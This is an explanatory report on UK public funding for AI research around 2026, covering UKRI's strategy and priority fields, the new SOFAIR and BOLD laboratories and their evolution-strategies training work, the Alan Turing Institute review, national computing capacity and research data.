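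Julia Lopez, the shadow science secretary, replied that the plan was not a cut but "an urgently needed redeployment of public funds". The money would go into a Sovereign Defence Fund for technologies with both military and civilian uses. Rathbone (2026) answered for CaSE in *Conservative Party plans highlight the shifting political landscape for UK R&D* that a shift this large would still stop much current research, some of which already supports national security. He also quoted James Cartlidge, the shadow defence secretary, who had said earlier that the fund would "kick off drone procurement". Buying drones is not research, so the two descriptions of the plan do not quite match.

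Kendall told the Commons in March that the Conservatives' plan would wipe out UKRI's funding for AI, advanced manufacturing and life sciences, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Those three budgets total £4.4 billion over four years, so the claim is fair as a comparison of size, but it does not describe the cuts the Conservatives have proposed. A fund for dual-use technology might well support some AI research.

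UKRI plans to spend about £1.6 billion a year on research grants of every kind, so cancelling all of them would still leave the Conservatives' proposed fund roughly £400 million a year short. A Conservative government would also have to take money from universities' block grants, research institutes, doctoral training or support for companies. If ministers themselves decided which grants were nonsense, they would come much closer to breaching the Haldane principle than Kendall did by setting a budget for AI.

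## Research on new AI systems

The first of the strategy's six priority areas, "Technology development and future foundations", is the closest to what most people would call AI research. UKRI wants the UK to be a global leader in five fields of AI by 2031. It also wants stronger British AI companies, and clear routes from a new algorithm to a trial in sectors such as energy and manufacturing. UKRI made its first major investment under the strategy in June 2026, when it committed up to £60 million to be shared by two university laboratories.

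### The five fields

| Field | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | People can find out why a system produced a particular result | A bank's system refuses a loan and shows that £3,000 more income would have changed the decision |
| Human-in-the-loop systems | People check, correct or approve the system's work as it goes along | Software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the patient |
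| Agentic AI | A system plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser | An agent searches papers on battery materials, picks candidates and runs simulations of them |
| Edge computing | AI runs on or near the device that collects the data, not in a distant data centre | A weeding robot recognises weeds with its own processor, in a field with no phone signal |
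| Sustainable models | AI needs less energy and other resources | A small model answers a council's routine enquiries with a tenth of the electricity of a large one |

The only reason UKRI gives in the strategy for choosing these five fields is that they are "areas of UK strength and potential". It gives no figures on researchers, publications or companies to support this, and does not compare the UK with other countries. Elsewhere in the strategy, it promises to address market failures, in which private companies invest too little, but does not say which of the five fields have this problem. UKRI introduces the list with "such as", so it can fund other fields too.

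The list is broad enough that researchers could fit most AI projects under at least one heading. Explainability and sustainability are qualities that any AI system might have, while edge computing concerns where a system runs. The weeding robot would count as edge computing, as agentic AI if it planned its own route, and as human-in-the-loop if the farmer had to approve each treatment.

There is still a reasonable case for much of the list. Progress in explainability, edge computing and sustainable models depends more on new ideas than on owning large data centres, which suits a country with strong universities and limited computing power. Agentic AI is the hardest to justify. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* describes the leading private laboratories as "racing" to build agents that generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results without direct human input, and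 UKRI has not identified any particular advantage the UK has in building them.

UKRI made a fuller case for explainability in August 2026, when it invited applications for research grants in that field. In UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, the argument is that worries about transparency, safety, bias and accountability have begun to hold back the use of AI in settings such as healthcare and finance. Systems that people can understand might therefore spread faster. The call covers several kinds of research:

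- explaining a single output, for example by finding the smallest change to the input that would have altered it
- mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behaviour to its internal workings
- examining the steps a system took, including its use of tools
- building models that are easier to interpret from the start, for instance by making them obey known laws of physics
- measuring how uncertain a system's answers are

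Each project can cost up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays 80%, or £482,000, over two years. The total fund in the August 2026 notice is £12.05 million, 20 times the maximum project cost, so UKRI seems to expect about 20 large projects or more small ones. UKRI would pay about £9.6 million of this. Applicants review one another's proposals, about eight per team, and UKRI uses these reviews to rank the proposals. Projects should start in February 2027, and UKRI does not expect them to produce new models or companies within two years. A similar call, *Transformative sustainable AI technologies (Grant)*, is for high-risk research on sustainability.

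These small grants seem to conflict with the slogan "fewer things, better". UKRI says that funding many small projects lets it take more risks, since the failure of one costs little. For the two laboratories, it concentrated its money instead.

### How one laboratory became two

UKRI originally planned a single laboratory. Its call for applications, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, invited proposals for research that could change the direction of AI development in areas "not currently pursued by commercial AI labs" because the work was too risky or at too early a stage. Applicants could choose their own research topics. They had until 31 March 2026 to apply, less than six weeks after the strategy came out, and an expert panel interviewed candidates in mid-April.

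The sums in the call are confusing because some are the full economic cost of the work, meaning its whole cost to a university, and others are what UKRI would actually pay. The offer had three parts:

1. An 18-month research grant with a full economic cost of up to £7.5 million. UKRI would pay 80%, or £6 million.
2. A six-year training grant of up to £1.9 million for at least ten doctoral students. UKRI would pay all of it.
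3. A five-year research grant with a full economic cost of up to £40 million, if the laboratory passed a review. UKRI would again pay 80%, or £32 million.

UKRI's contributions add up to £39.9 million, which it rounded to £40 million. The full cost would have been £49.4 million, leaving the universities to find up to £9.5 million from other sources.

On 23 June UKRI announced two laboratories instead of one. University College London (UCL) leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), and Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD). The total funding rose from £40 million to up to £60 million, which the government's press release, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, described as going "further than first planned". However, each laboratory can expect less than the single winner would have received. BOLD (2026) gives its own maximum as £30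 million, which leaves up to £30 million for SOFAIR.

| UKRI's contribution | Original plan, one laboratory (£m) | June 2026, each laboratory (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| First research grant and training grant | 7.9 | about 8 |
| Research grant after the review | up to 32 | up to about 22 |
| Total | up to 40 | up to 30 |

All of the reduction falls on the later research grant, which is about 30% smaller than the amount offered in the call. The £60 million is a maximum, of which only about £16 million was committed in June. The other £44 million depends on the review. The laboratories were due to submit detailed plans about six months into their first grants, and UKRI aimed to announce the results by the start of February 2027. Six months is too short to show whether a new approach to AI works, so the reviewers will have to judge mainly the plans, the people and the partnerships.

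If the five-year grants start in May 2027, as the call proposed, they will run until spring 2032. The government described the £60 million as part of the £1.6 billion, but that budget ends in March 2030. UKRI is therefore promising two years of funding that the Treasury has not yet provided, and some of the research will finish after the strategy's 2031 deadline.

Computing is provided separately from the grants. The call guaranteed the equivalent of 2 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, through the national AI Research Resource. That is about 228 GPUs running constantly all year.

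### SOFAIR

David Barber of UCL directs SOFAIR, working with researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. He also leads the Gen AI Hub, a collaboration between universities and companies that EPSRC has funded since 2024. Barber said that the hub greatly strengthened the bid and that many of its members joined the laboratory (Niven, *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*).

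SOFAIR aims to create open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, possibly including ordinary home computers. Memory is one obstacle. A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, several times the memory of a good consumer graphics card. Developers can already shrink such a model by storing each number less precisely, which reduces its quality somewhat, but SOFAIR wants to redesign the systems themselves.

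Its programme has three strands, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. The first is architecture, the pattern of calculations that turns a model's input into an output. Nearly all large language models use variants of the transformer architecture, which compares each word with the words before it and so needs more memory and computation as a text gets longer. A different architecture might keep a compact running summary instead. The second is training, including what a model learns from and how it adjusts its parameters. The third is distributed systems, which divide work among many computers.

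The researchers plan to test their ideas on their own open-source model, which will handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. They also hope to improve how models reason, estimate their uncertainty and explain their answers. Some of the proposed architectures draw on how the brain combines different kinds of thinking, so the team includes neuroscientists as well as computer scientists, mathematicians and statisticians.

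The Oxford members include Yarin Gal, Mark van der Wilk, Michael Bronstein and Michael Wooldridge. In August the University of Edinburgh (2026) advertised five SOFAIR posts on new architectures for language models, under Frank Keller, Mirella Lapata, Amos Storkey and Ivan Titov. The contracts last only 14 months, presumably because the larger grant is not yet certain.

UKRI hopes that SOFAIR will make Britain less dependent on a few large technology companies. An open model that runs on a hospital's own computers would help, even if it were less capable than the best commercial systems, because the hospital could keep using it if commercial suppliers raised their prices or changed their terms. But SOFAIR will have to compete with the open models that companies already give away, many of which run on modest hardware.

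### BOLD

BOLD has a narrower and more unusual agenda. Jakob Foerster of Oxford directs it, with Ani Calinescu at Oxford, Tim Rocktäschel and Laura Toni at UCL, and Antoine Cully at Imperial College London. They have combined five research groups into one laboratory because they believe a single professor's group is now too small for many important questions in AI.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) sets out three lines of research. The first is new ways to train AI without backpropagation, the standard method. The second is AI that works with people, for example as a "co-scientist" that helps a research team generate and test hypotheses. The third is robots that learn from limited data using their onboard computing power. The second and third correspond closely to human-in-the-loop systems and edge computing in UKRI's list.

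The work on training is the most fundamental. To train a model with backpropagation, a computer runs the model on some data and measures the error in its output. It then works backwards through the model's layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. This is very effective, but the computer has to store many intermediate results, and when thousands of chips share the work they must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Companies therefore put the chips close together in large data centres.

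Evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s, avoid the backward calculation. The computer makes many copies of the model, changes each one's parameters at random, and scores how well each copy performs. It then shifts the original model towards the changes that scored well. If M is a table of the model's parameters, Eᵢ the random change to copy i, fᵢ that copy's score, N the number of copies and α the size of the step, the update is:

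M ← M + α × (f₁E₁ + f₂E₂ + … + f_N E_N) / N

The computers only need to send one another the scores, because each can recreate the others' random changes if it has the seeds, or starting numbers, of their random number generators. This makes the method a good candidate for training across scattered machines with slow connections.

The drawback is that every copy needs its own set of random changes, as large as the model itself. Two of the groups now in BOLD found a way round this before the laboratory existed. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each table of changes by multiplying two thin tables together. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has about 16.8 million entries. In the simplest version of EGGROLL, the two thin tables have 8,192 entries between them, about 2,000 times fewer. For models with billions of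 parameters and large numbers of copies, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL, with up to 1,048,576 copies at once, to train a small language model that calculates only with whole numbers, which makes it difficult to train with backpropagation. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer trained with backpropagation, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58 (lower is better). The comparison favours EGGROLL because the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, and developers normally use more effective variants. EGGROLL also improved the reasoning of already trained models about as well as a standard method did.

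*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026), a follow-up by two researchers at Purdue University in the United States, calculates how much random error an update contains. By its formula, even a million random changes to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters leave an error about four times as large as the true signal. The thin tables add less than 0.1% to the variance of that error. The method can still work because the errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but it needs a great deal of computation. The paper also includes an artificial case in which EGGROLL pushes a model away from the best solution.

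Kaya and Hashemi then improved the method. EGGROLL tests each random change twice, once adding it and once subtracting it. Their version tests each change once and compares the score with the average score of the other copies, so the same computing power can test twice as many changes. With equal training time, it raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters by 14.1 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. It did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 experiments, the largest of which used a model with 14 billion parameters. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) examines another problem, the loss of earlier abilities.

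EGGROLL is a promising alternative for some kinds of training, particularly when the only feedback is whether a final answer was right, but nobody has shown that it can replace backpropagation for training a leading model from scratch. Public research money makes sense at roughly this stage, when the results are encouraging and the doubts are serious, but the benefits would be large if the doubts turned out to be wrong.

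### What has become of the Alan Turing Institute's funding

UKRI already funds a national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, through EPSRC. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* lists health, the environment, and defence and security among the purposes of the institute's current core funding. According to AcademicJobs, the money covers five years from 2024, an average of £20 million a year. The two new laboratories will together receive at most £10 million a year.

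The institute spent the next year reorganising, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced she would leave (The Alan Turing Institute accounts, 2025). In early April 2026 UKRI published a review that found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory" (UKTN, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review*, 2026). The reviewers wanted the institute to have a single purpose centred on national resilience, security and defence. They also recommended that it agree with EPSRC how to measure value for money (Research Live, *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*).

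UKRI chose to reform the institute rather than abandon it. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* commits UKRI to helping the incoming chief executive write a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors will then examine. According to AcademicJobs, the £100 million runs until 2029, so the reforms will matter most when UKRI decides how much to give the institute after that.

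The review also helps to explain why UKRI went elsewhere for fundamental research. An institute centred on defence and security is unlikely to suit open-ended work on new architectures, most of which the researchers intend to publish. UKRI expects both laboratories to work with the Turing, but they are taking over much of the role in fundamental AI that a national institute might have had.

### Whether £60 million can matter

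Private laboratories spend far more than BOLD will receive, which is at most £30 million over six years, or £5 million a year. A company with an annual research and computing budget of £5 billion, a low figure for a leading AI developer in late 2026, spends £30 million in just over two days.

The gap in computing is just as wide. The largest private clusters have more than 100,000 GPUs, over 400 times the 228 or so that UKRI guarantees each laboratory. BOLD hopes to reach the equivalent of 5,000 high-end GPUs, which would narrow the gap considerably. That is about 22 times the public guarantee, so most of it would have to come from other sources. BOLD's partners include the GPU makers AMD and NVIDIA.

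Each laboratory gets 3 million GPU hours for its first 18 months, which is just about enough to train a serious model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours for the final training of its V3 model, which was among the best open models when it came out in December 2024. A training run of that size would leave almost no time for the experiments that come first, and the resulting model would be well behind the leaders by now. SOFAIR's plan for a "frontier" model, one among the most advanced in the world, is therefore the least convincing part of either programme, although a smaller model would still work as a testbed.

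AI agents make the objection stronger. The best commercial agents can now finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, and their developers use them heavily in their own research. A company that once ignored an unusual training method because its staff were busy could now have agents try it over a weekend. University researchers can use many of the same agents, but they will then have more ideas than they have computing power to test, so whoever owns the most chips will benefit most.

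Foerster accepts most of this. When UKRI announced the laboratories, he said that Britain would not get ahead in AI just by outspending the technology giants, and that BOLD would look for different ways to build AI. Important ideas have come from small budgets before. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the modern boom in AI, on two consumer graphics cards.

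Companies also have reasons to neglect some research directions. A business that has spent billions on data centres gains less than its smaller rivals from a method that makes large data centres unnecessary, and has little reason to publish one. It also needs results soon enough to satisfy investors, while BOLD can spend several years on an idea that may fail. Public money can make up for both problems. The laboratories also plan to release their code and models, so other researchers can build on them, as the Purdue team did with EGGROLL.

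This argument supports the two laboratories better than it supports UKRI's five fields. Companies have strong reasons to work on efficient models as well as agents. Electricity and chips are among their largest costs, and phone makers already want AI that runs on a phone. UKRI would have to look for the neglected questions within each field. BOLD's work on training without backpropagation is a good example, though companies haven't entirely neglected it, since one of the researchers behind EGGROLL works at NVIDIA.

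Open publication also limits what Britain gains. If BOLD finds a better way to train AI, a company in California or Hangzhou can adopt it the same week and run it on far more chips. British hospitals and businesses would still benefit from cheaper AI, which is one of UKRI's aims. But they might keep buying it from the same foreign suppliers, a dependence UKRI also wants the laboratories to reduce.

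The laboratories will cost up to £60 million, less than 4% of the AI budget, which is a reasonable gamble. They are most likely to matter if they use their limited computing power to test ideas that a small experiment can support or refute, and leave trying to match the largest models to companies that can afford it.

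## Computing power and data for researchers

BOLD and SOFAIR are each guaranteed public computing time, but most university researchers have to apply for it. Many of the plans in the strategy's sixth priority area, on data and infrastructure, come from DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which UKRI has promised to help deliver.

### Why researchers share computers, and how they get time

Suppose a university team wants to train a model on 100 GPUs for three weeks, which takes about 50,000 GPU hours. Renting them at £2 per GPU hour would cost £100,000, a sixth of the largest project budget in UKRI's call for research on explainable AI. Buying them at £25,000 each would cost £2.5 million, and they might sit unused once the team had finished. On a shared machine, another team can start using the GPUs the same day. Shared machines also have fast connections between their GPUs, so hundreds can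 work on one model.

According to techUK, an independent review in 2023 found significant shortages of publicly owned computing power and recommended machines designed for AI. The government responded with the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a pool of computers that researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free.

Applying for time on the machine is much like applying for a grant. The team explains its research question, its software and how many GPU hours it needs. Reviewers consider whether the project is worthwhile and whether the software will make good use of the machine. A successful team gets an allocation of GPU hours and submits its jobs to a queue. Each job uses up part of the allocation as it runs, so a ten-hour job on 64 GPUs uses 640 GPU hours.

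In June 2026 the government invited applications for time on Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the pool, for research in fields such as nuclear fusion and medicine. According to AcademicJobs' *UK Government Opens Compute Resources for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), each project could get between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours, but no money. The upper limit is equivalent to 160 GPUs running all year.

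DSIT's policy for allocating computing time is "inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone eligible can apply, but the department prefers ambitious projects with credible plans to many small ones. It also reserves time for the AI Security Institute and for companies backed by its Sovereign AI Unit, and lets the institute and the unit decide how to use their shares. Everyone else competes for time for short general projects or longer programmes on the government's scientific priorities.

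### The twentyfold goal

In the roadmap, DSIT planned to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. More than £1 billion of this was for AIRR, and up to £750 million was for the new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The main goal was to expand AIRR twentyfold, from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One AI exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, at the lower precision that AI models can use.

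According to DSIT, capacity had just risen from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS, mainly because Isambard-AI had opened. A twentyfold increase from the 2024 level would have meant only 40 exaFLOPS, so the department chose the more demanding base year. The goal covers only AIRR, not the Edinburgh machine or private data centres.

The target also depends on much cheaper computing. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, describes AIRR's first phase as a £250 million project, or about £12 million for each of its 21 exaFLOPS. If DSIT spends £1 billion on the other 399, it can afford only £2.5 million for each, so every pound must buy nearly five times as much capacity as before. This is possible because AI chips improve quickly. But chip makers also quote higher speeds for less precise arithmetic, so DSIT could appear to meet part of its target by counting less precise calculations.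 UKRI is planning a more useful test, a library of real research programs on which buyers can compare machines.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so 420 exaFLOPS is equivalent to about 109,000 such GPUs, roughly the size of a single large private cluster today. DSIT expected demand for computing at the frontier of AI to grow 10,000-fold by 2030, so even a twentyfold expansion would leave British universities far behind the leading companies.

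### The machines and funds

| Machine or fund | Public money | Capacity | Site | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (AIRR) | Most of the £250m first phase | 5,448 GPUs | Bristol | Open since July 2025 |
| Zenith, the upgrade of DAWN (AIRR) | £36m | Six times DAWN | Cambridge | Launched June 2026 |
| Cloud service (AIRR) | Up to £250m | Not fixed | Several companies' data centres | Not yet open in July 2026 |
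| New AI supercomputer (AIRR) | £750m | 20 to 30 megawatts | Not chosen by July 2026 | First part due early 2028 |
| National supercomputer | Up to £750m | 24 megawatts | Edinburgh | Under construction, due early 2028 |
| Cirrus (National Compute Resource) | £19.5m | 184,320 processor cores | Edinburgh | Expansion open since August 2026 |
| Charger (National Compute Resource) | £19.5m | Over 37,000 processor cores | Scotland, led by UCL | Due later in 2026 |
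| Baskerville (National Compute Resource) | £18m | GPU-based | Birmingham | Due in 2026-27 |
| Cambridge's National Compute Resource | About £19m, apparently part of the £36m | GPU-based | Cambridge | Not running in August 2026 |

Isambard-AI provides most of AIRR's present capacity. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, switched it on in July 2025 (Digital Health, *UK's Compute Roadmap will harness AI to develop medical cures*, 2025). AIRR's other original machine, DAWN in Cambridge, supported more than 350 projects before Zenith replaced it, according to Cambridge University Hospitals.

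Zenith is the first AIRR system to use AMD's MI355X chips. BeBeez (2026) reported that Cambridge promised a sixfold increase in computing power but had not published the exact specifications by the launch. One early use of Zenith was to retrain IceNet, a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice months ahead. The University of Cambridge says the retraining has made IceNet more accurate.

The cloud service will let researchers rent GPUs from commercial data centres through AIRR. DSIT wants it for sudden peaks in demand and for inference (running a trained model). DSIT plans to hire one company to buy capacity from several cloud providers and connect it to AIRR (*AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, 2025). The £250 million includes VAT, which leaves £214 million for the service.

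The cloud contract is late. An early notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, gave a start date of 16 March 2026. DSIT later moved the start to 23 June and brought the end date forward by a year, to March 2029, with a possible extension. At the end of July the department still described the service as a future addition.

The largest addition to AIRR will be a £750 million AI supercomputer, which the government announced in June 2026. It is separate from the Edinburgh machine, which has the same budget. The roadmap already included about £750 million for later expansion of AIRR, so this is probably not new money.

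DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited organisations to offer a site, allocates £400 million of the budget to specialised inference hardware, including £150 million for new kinds of chip. The other £350 million has to cover conventional hardware, the data centre and its infrastructure. The first part should open in early 2028 and the full system in 2029-30. Most of the twentyfold goal therefore depends on a machine that had no site in July 2026 and is due to be finished only just in time. The notice still named DSIT as the lead when it was last updated, nine days after the government created BIST.

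### Edinburgh's supercomputer and the year without one

Researchers will use the Edinburgh supercomputer for simulations, such as those of aircraft, floods or blood flow, and for AI. DSIT expected it to rank among the world's five most powerful supercomputers by 2025 standards. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, will run it.

DSIT originally planned to open the supercomputer in early 2027. UKRI and EPCC began looking for a supplier only at the end of July 2026, and EPCC (2026) now expects to name one in early 2027 and start the service in the first quarter of 2028. The building is on schedule, and its steel frame was complete by September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). UKRI budgeted £240 million for the project in 2026-27, but some of that money will probably move to later years because the project will have no supplier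 for most of that year.

UKRI decided to close the current national supercomputer, ARCHER2, more than 12 months before its delayed successor arrives. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called the decision inexplicable. In January 2025 the government extended ARCHER2 only to November 2026, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. That would have left a gap of a few months under the original timetable, but UKRI did not extend ARCHER2 further when its successor was delayed.

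Smaller machines will fill part of the gap. In March 2026 UKRI announced £76 million for four National Compute Resources, mid-sized systems open to researchers in every subject. Two use GPUs, and two use central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that suit many traditional simulations. Cirrus gained about 110,000 processor cores, and Charger will add at least 37,000, which together is about a fifth of ARCHER2's 750,000. Newer cores are faster, so computing capacity will fall by less than the number of cores, but many users will still have to wait longer or run smaller simulations.

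UKRI announced four National Compute Resources in *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*, with at least two due to start in summer 2026. Only one was running by August, according to the Cirrus team (2026), which also counted six resources in the initial set rather than four. UKRI still has time to meet its target of at least four for 2026-27.

The £76 million also seems to overlap with the £36 million for Cambridge. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) includes Cambridge's National Compute Resource in the £36 million. Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* splits the £36 million into £16 million from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI. Edinburgh, UCL and Birmingham receive £57 million of the £76 million, which leaves £19 million for Cambridge, close to UKRI's £20 million. The two announcements therefore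 probably total about £92 million, not £112 million.

### Making data usable

Researchers also need suitable data to train their models. UKRI's strategy promises investment in FAIR data, which stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Take a set of X-ray measurements of a protein from the Diamond Light Source:

- It is findable if it has a permanent identifier and a description in a searchable catalogue.
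- It is accessible if a researcher can see how to obtain it, even if that requires permission.
- It is interoperable if it uses standard formats and units, so that software can combine it with measurements from elsewhere.
- It is reusable if it comes with a licence and a record of how the scientists made the measurements.

Without these details, an AI developer might spend weeks working out what each column of numbers means. UKRI will require all relevant experimental data from the facilities it owns to meet the FAIR principles by 2030, according to techUK. The UK government also plans more storage at Diamond and new data stores close to the supercomputers in Bristol and Edinburgh, which would avoid moving huge files across the country. UKRI set itself a deadline of September 2026 to simplify the rules on research data.

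Medical records can be FAIR without being public. Researchers usually analyse them in a Trusted Research Environment, a secure computer system that they can log in to but cannot take records out of. Suppose a team wants to predict which people with type 2 diabetes will develop kidney failure, using the GP and hospital records of 200,000 patients:

1. The team applies to the organisations that control the records. It explains how the research would benefit the public and names everyone who needs access.
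2. Staff link each patient's GP and hospital records, then replace names and NHS numbers with codes. They supply only what the project needs, such as a patient's age instead of a date of birth.
3. The researchers log in remotely and train their model inside the system. They cannot download the records or email them to a colleague.
4. When they want to publish a result, staff check that it does not identify anyone. If one table shows 412 patients in a county and another shows 411 outside a certain village, the difference reveals that one patient lives there. Staff would hold back one of the tables.

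The second step is not enough, since a rare disease combined with an age and a place can identify someone without a name. AI makes the fourth step harder because staff cannot check a trained model's millions of parameters by reading them, as they would a table, and the model may contain details of individual patients. Staff can test whether an outsider could extract such details, or keep the model inside the secure system and let others use it there.

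The team may also run short of computing power. Many Trusted Research Environments have few GPUs, and researchers cannot simply copy patients' records to Isambard-AI. In its roadmap, DSIT plans to solve this with a network of National Supercomputing Centres that combine large machines with secure access to data. EPCC is the first.

The data need to be representative as well as secure. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, warns that AI trained on poor data could make health inequalities worse. If the diabetes records included few patients from one ethnic group, for example, the model might miss early signs of kidney failure in that group. Some of UKRI's largest data investments could help. In 2026-27, UKRI expects UK Biobank, a long-running health study, to complete protein measurements for all 500,000 of its participants, and Our Future Health, a newer study, to reach 3.75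 million participants.

### Electricity and emissions

UKRI wants "more environmentally sustainable" computing by 2031, with facilities that "reduce emissions and improve service". The strategy gives no figures for these goals or for its other outcomes. It also does not specify whether UKRI intends to cut total emissions or only emissions per calculation.

Total electricity use will almost certainly rise because UKRI is adding far more capacity than it is retiring, although newer chips do more work with the same energy. If the Edinburgh supercomputer used its full 24 megawatts all year, it would consume about 210 gigawatt-hours, as much as 78,000 typical British homes. At 125 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the recent British average, this would cause about 26,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Cleaner electricity would reduce these emissions. The new AIRR machine could use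 even more power.

DSIT promised in the roadmap that all AIRR systems would have "clear sustainability metrics", but did not set any. When it asked organisations to offer a site for the new AI supercomputer, it allowed up to 500 words on the building and 100 on sustainability and energy efficiency. UKRI could make its promise testable by publishing each machine's annual electricity use and emissions, and the amount of computing it provided.

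### More applicants than hours

Demand for public computing is well above supply. In 2025, DSIT described existing systems as "routinely oversubscribed" and said some researchers were limiting their ambitions as a result. Most of those systems were due to reach end of life within 18 months, so some of the new capacity only replaces what researchers already had.

The best recent figures come from start-ups. In three months, they requested over 67 million GPU hours in more than 200 applications to the government's Sovereign AI Fund, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could provide at most 48 million in a year, with no downtime and no other users. The start-ups alone could have used all of Isambard-AI's capacity, although companies may well ask for more than they need when computing is free, and some projects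 would last more than a year.

The government responded in June 2026 by doubling the AIRR computing time for companies that the fund supports. BOLD and SOFAIR are together guaranteed another 4 million hours a year, about 8% of Isambard-AI's maximum. Until the cloud service and the new supercomputer open, these commitments leave less computing time for other users. British researchers can also apply to use some of Europe's largest supercomputers through the UK's membership of the EuroHPC partnership.

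### Paying to run the machines

Critics of programmes like this often object that governments buy hardware but provide too little for electricity, maintenance and skilled staff. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, the Edinburgh supercomputer's electricity would cost up to £42 million a year. UKRI's £750 million is for a supercomputing service, so it presumably covers some running costs, but the budget ends in March 2030, about two years after the machine is due to open. Funding after that will depend on the next Spending Review. DSIT said only that it "may" provide additional money for the new AIRR machine's operating costs.

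A supercomputer also needs engineers to keep it running and specialists to help researchers adapt their software, since a program written for one GPU will not automatically work well on a thousand. The University of Cambridge computing team worked for 18 months to launch Zenith. Engineers and specialists like these can often earn more in industry, which is one reason UKRI wants to improve their careers.

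UKRI funds the running costs of the National Compute Resources as well as their hardware. According to its *Application form for host sites*, each site could receive up to £9.5 million for hardware and up to £2 million a year for five years for power, user support and other running costs. Edinburgh and UCL each received the maximum of £19.5 million, slightly more than half of which is for running the service. Applicants also had to show that they could provide a skilled team.

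Whether £2 million a year is enough depends on the machine. One that used half a megawatt would need about £0.9 million of electricity a year at 20p per kilowatt-hour. The remaining £1.1 million would pay for about 14 specialists at £80,000 each, including pensions and other costs, which seems adequate for a mid-sized system. UKRI is also setting up centres to train new users, and DSIT has promised stable multi-year funding and regular replacement of old machines.

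UKRI has therefore dealt with the objection for its smaller machines, at least until 2031. The two £750 million supercomputers will cost far more to run, and no published funding covers the whole working life of either. The closure of ARCHER2 is a reason to doubt the promise of stable funding, because one of the roadmap's main aims was to avoid such gaps.

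## Using AI in other sciences

The strategy's second priority area, "AI transforming research", pays for AI as a tool in subjects such as chemistry, medicine and nuclear fusion. For example, chemists might train a model on thousands of measurements of battery materials, then make and test only the candidates it ranks highest. By 2031 UKRI wants "faster, reproducible science across disciplines", fair access to AI tools and data for researchers throughout the UK, and consortia that work on global challenges. UKRI's first action in this area is to help deliver a government plan published three months before the strategy.

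### The AI for Science Strategy

DSIT published the AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, with up to £137 million to spend on it. The UK government chose five fields for their existing strength in Britain, their fit with the Industrial Strategy and the scope for progress with AI:

- engineering biology, where AI can design new proteins for making drugs or fuels
- fusion energy, where it can help to control the hot gas inside a reactor
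- materials science, where it can pick out promising compounds from millions of possibilities
- medical research, where it can find signs of disease in scans and health records
- quantum technologies, where it can speed up the design of new devices

UKRI's own strategy adds "high potential areas" elsewhere in science, engineering and environmental science. UKRI has also invited bids for about four projects on AI in social science, costing up to £875,000 in total.

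The strategy does not divide the £137 million among the five fields or among its 15 actions. If DSIT spread the money evenly over the fields and over four years, each field would get about £7 million a year. The strategy mentions that three American ventures that want to automate scientific discovery, Lila Sciences, Edison Scientific and Periodic Labs, have raised almost $1 billion between them, several times that budget.

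DSIT's main argument is that a lack of suitable data holds AI back in most sciences. Its example of what good data makes possible is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, where researchers had been depositing measured structures in a standard format since 1971. By 2020 the bank held 172,816 structures. AlphaFold's database now has predictions for more than 200 million proteins. DSIT says materials science and neuroscience lack a comparable system because they have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank.

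The department prefers creating new datasets to cleaning up old ones. UKRI will also run three to five pilots to collect "dark data", such as the results of failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish. A model trained only on successful chemical reactions tends to predict success too often.

This is a sensible use of a small budget, since many teams can share a good dataset, but it will not produce an AlphaFold in every field. Biologists had a precise question, which was what shape a given chain of amino acids folds into, and they could check each answer against a measurement. Few questions in neuroscience are both that precise and that easy to check.

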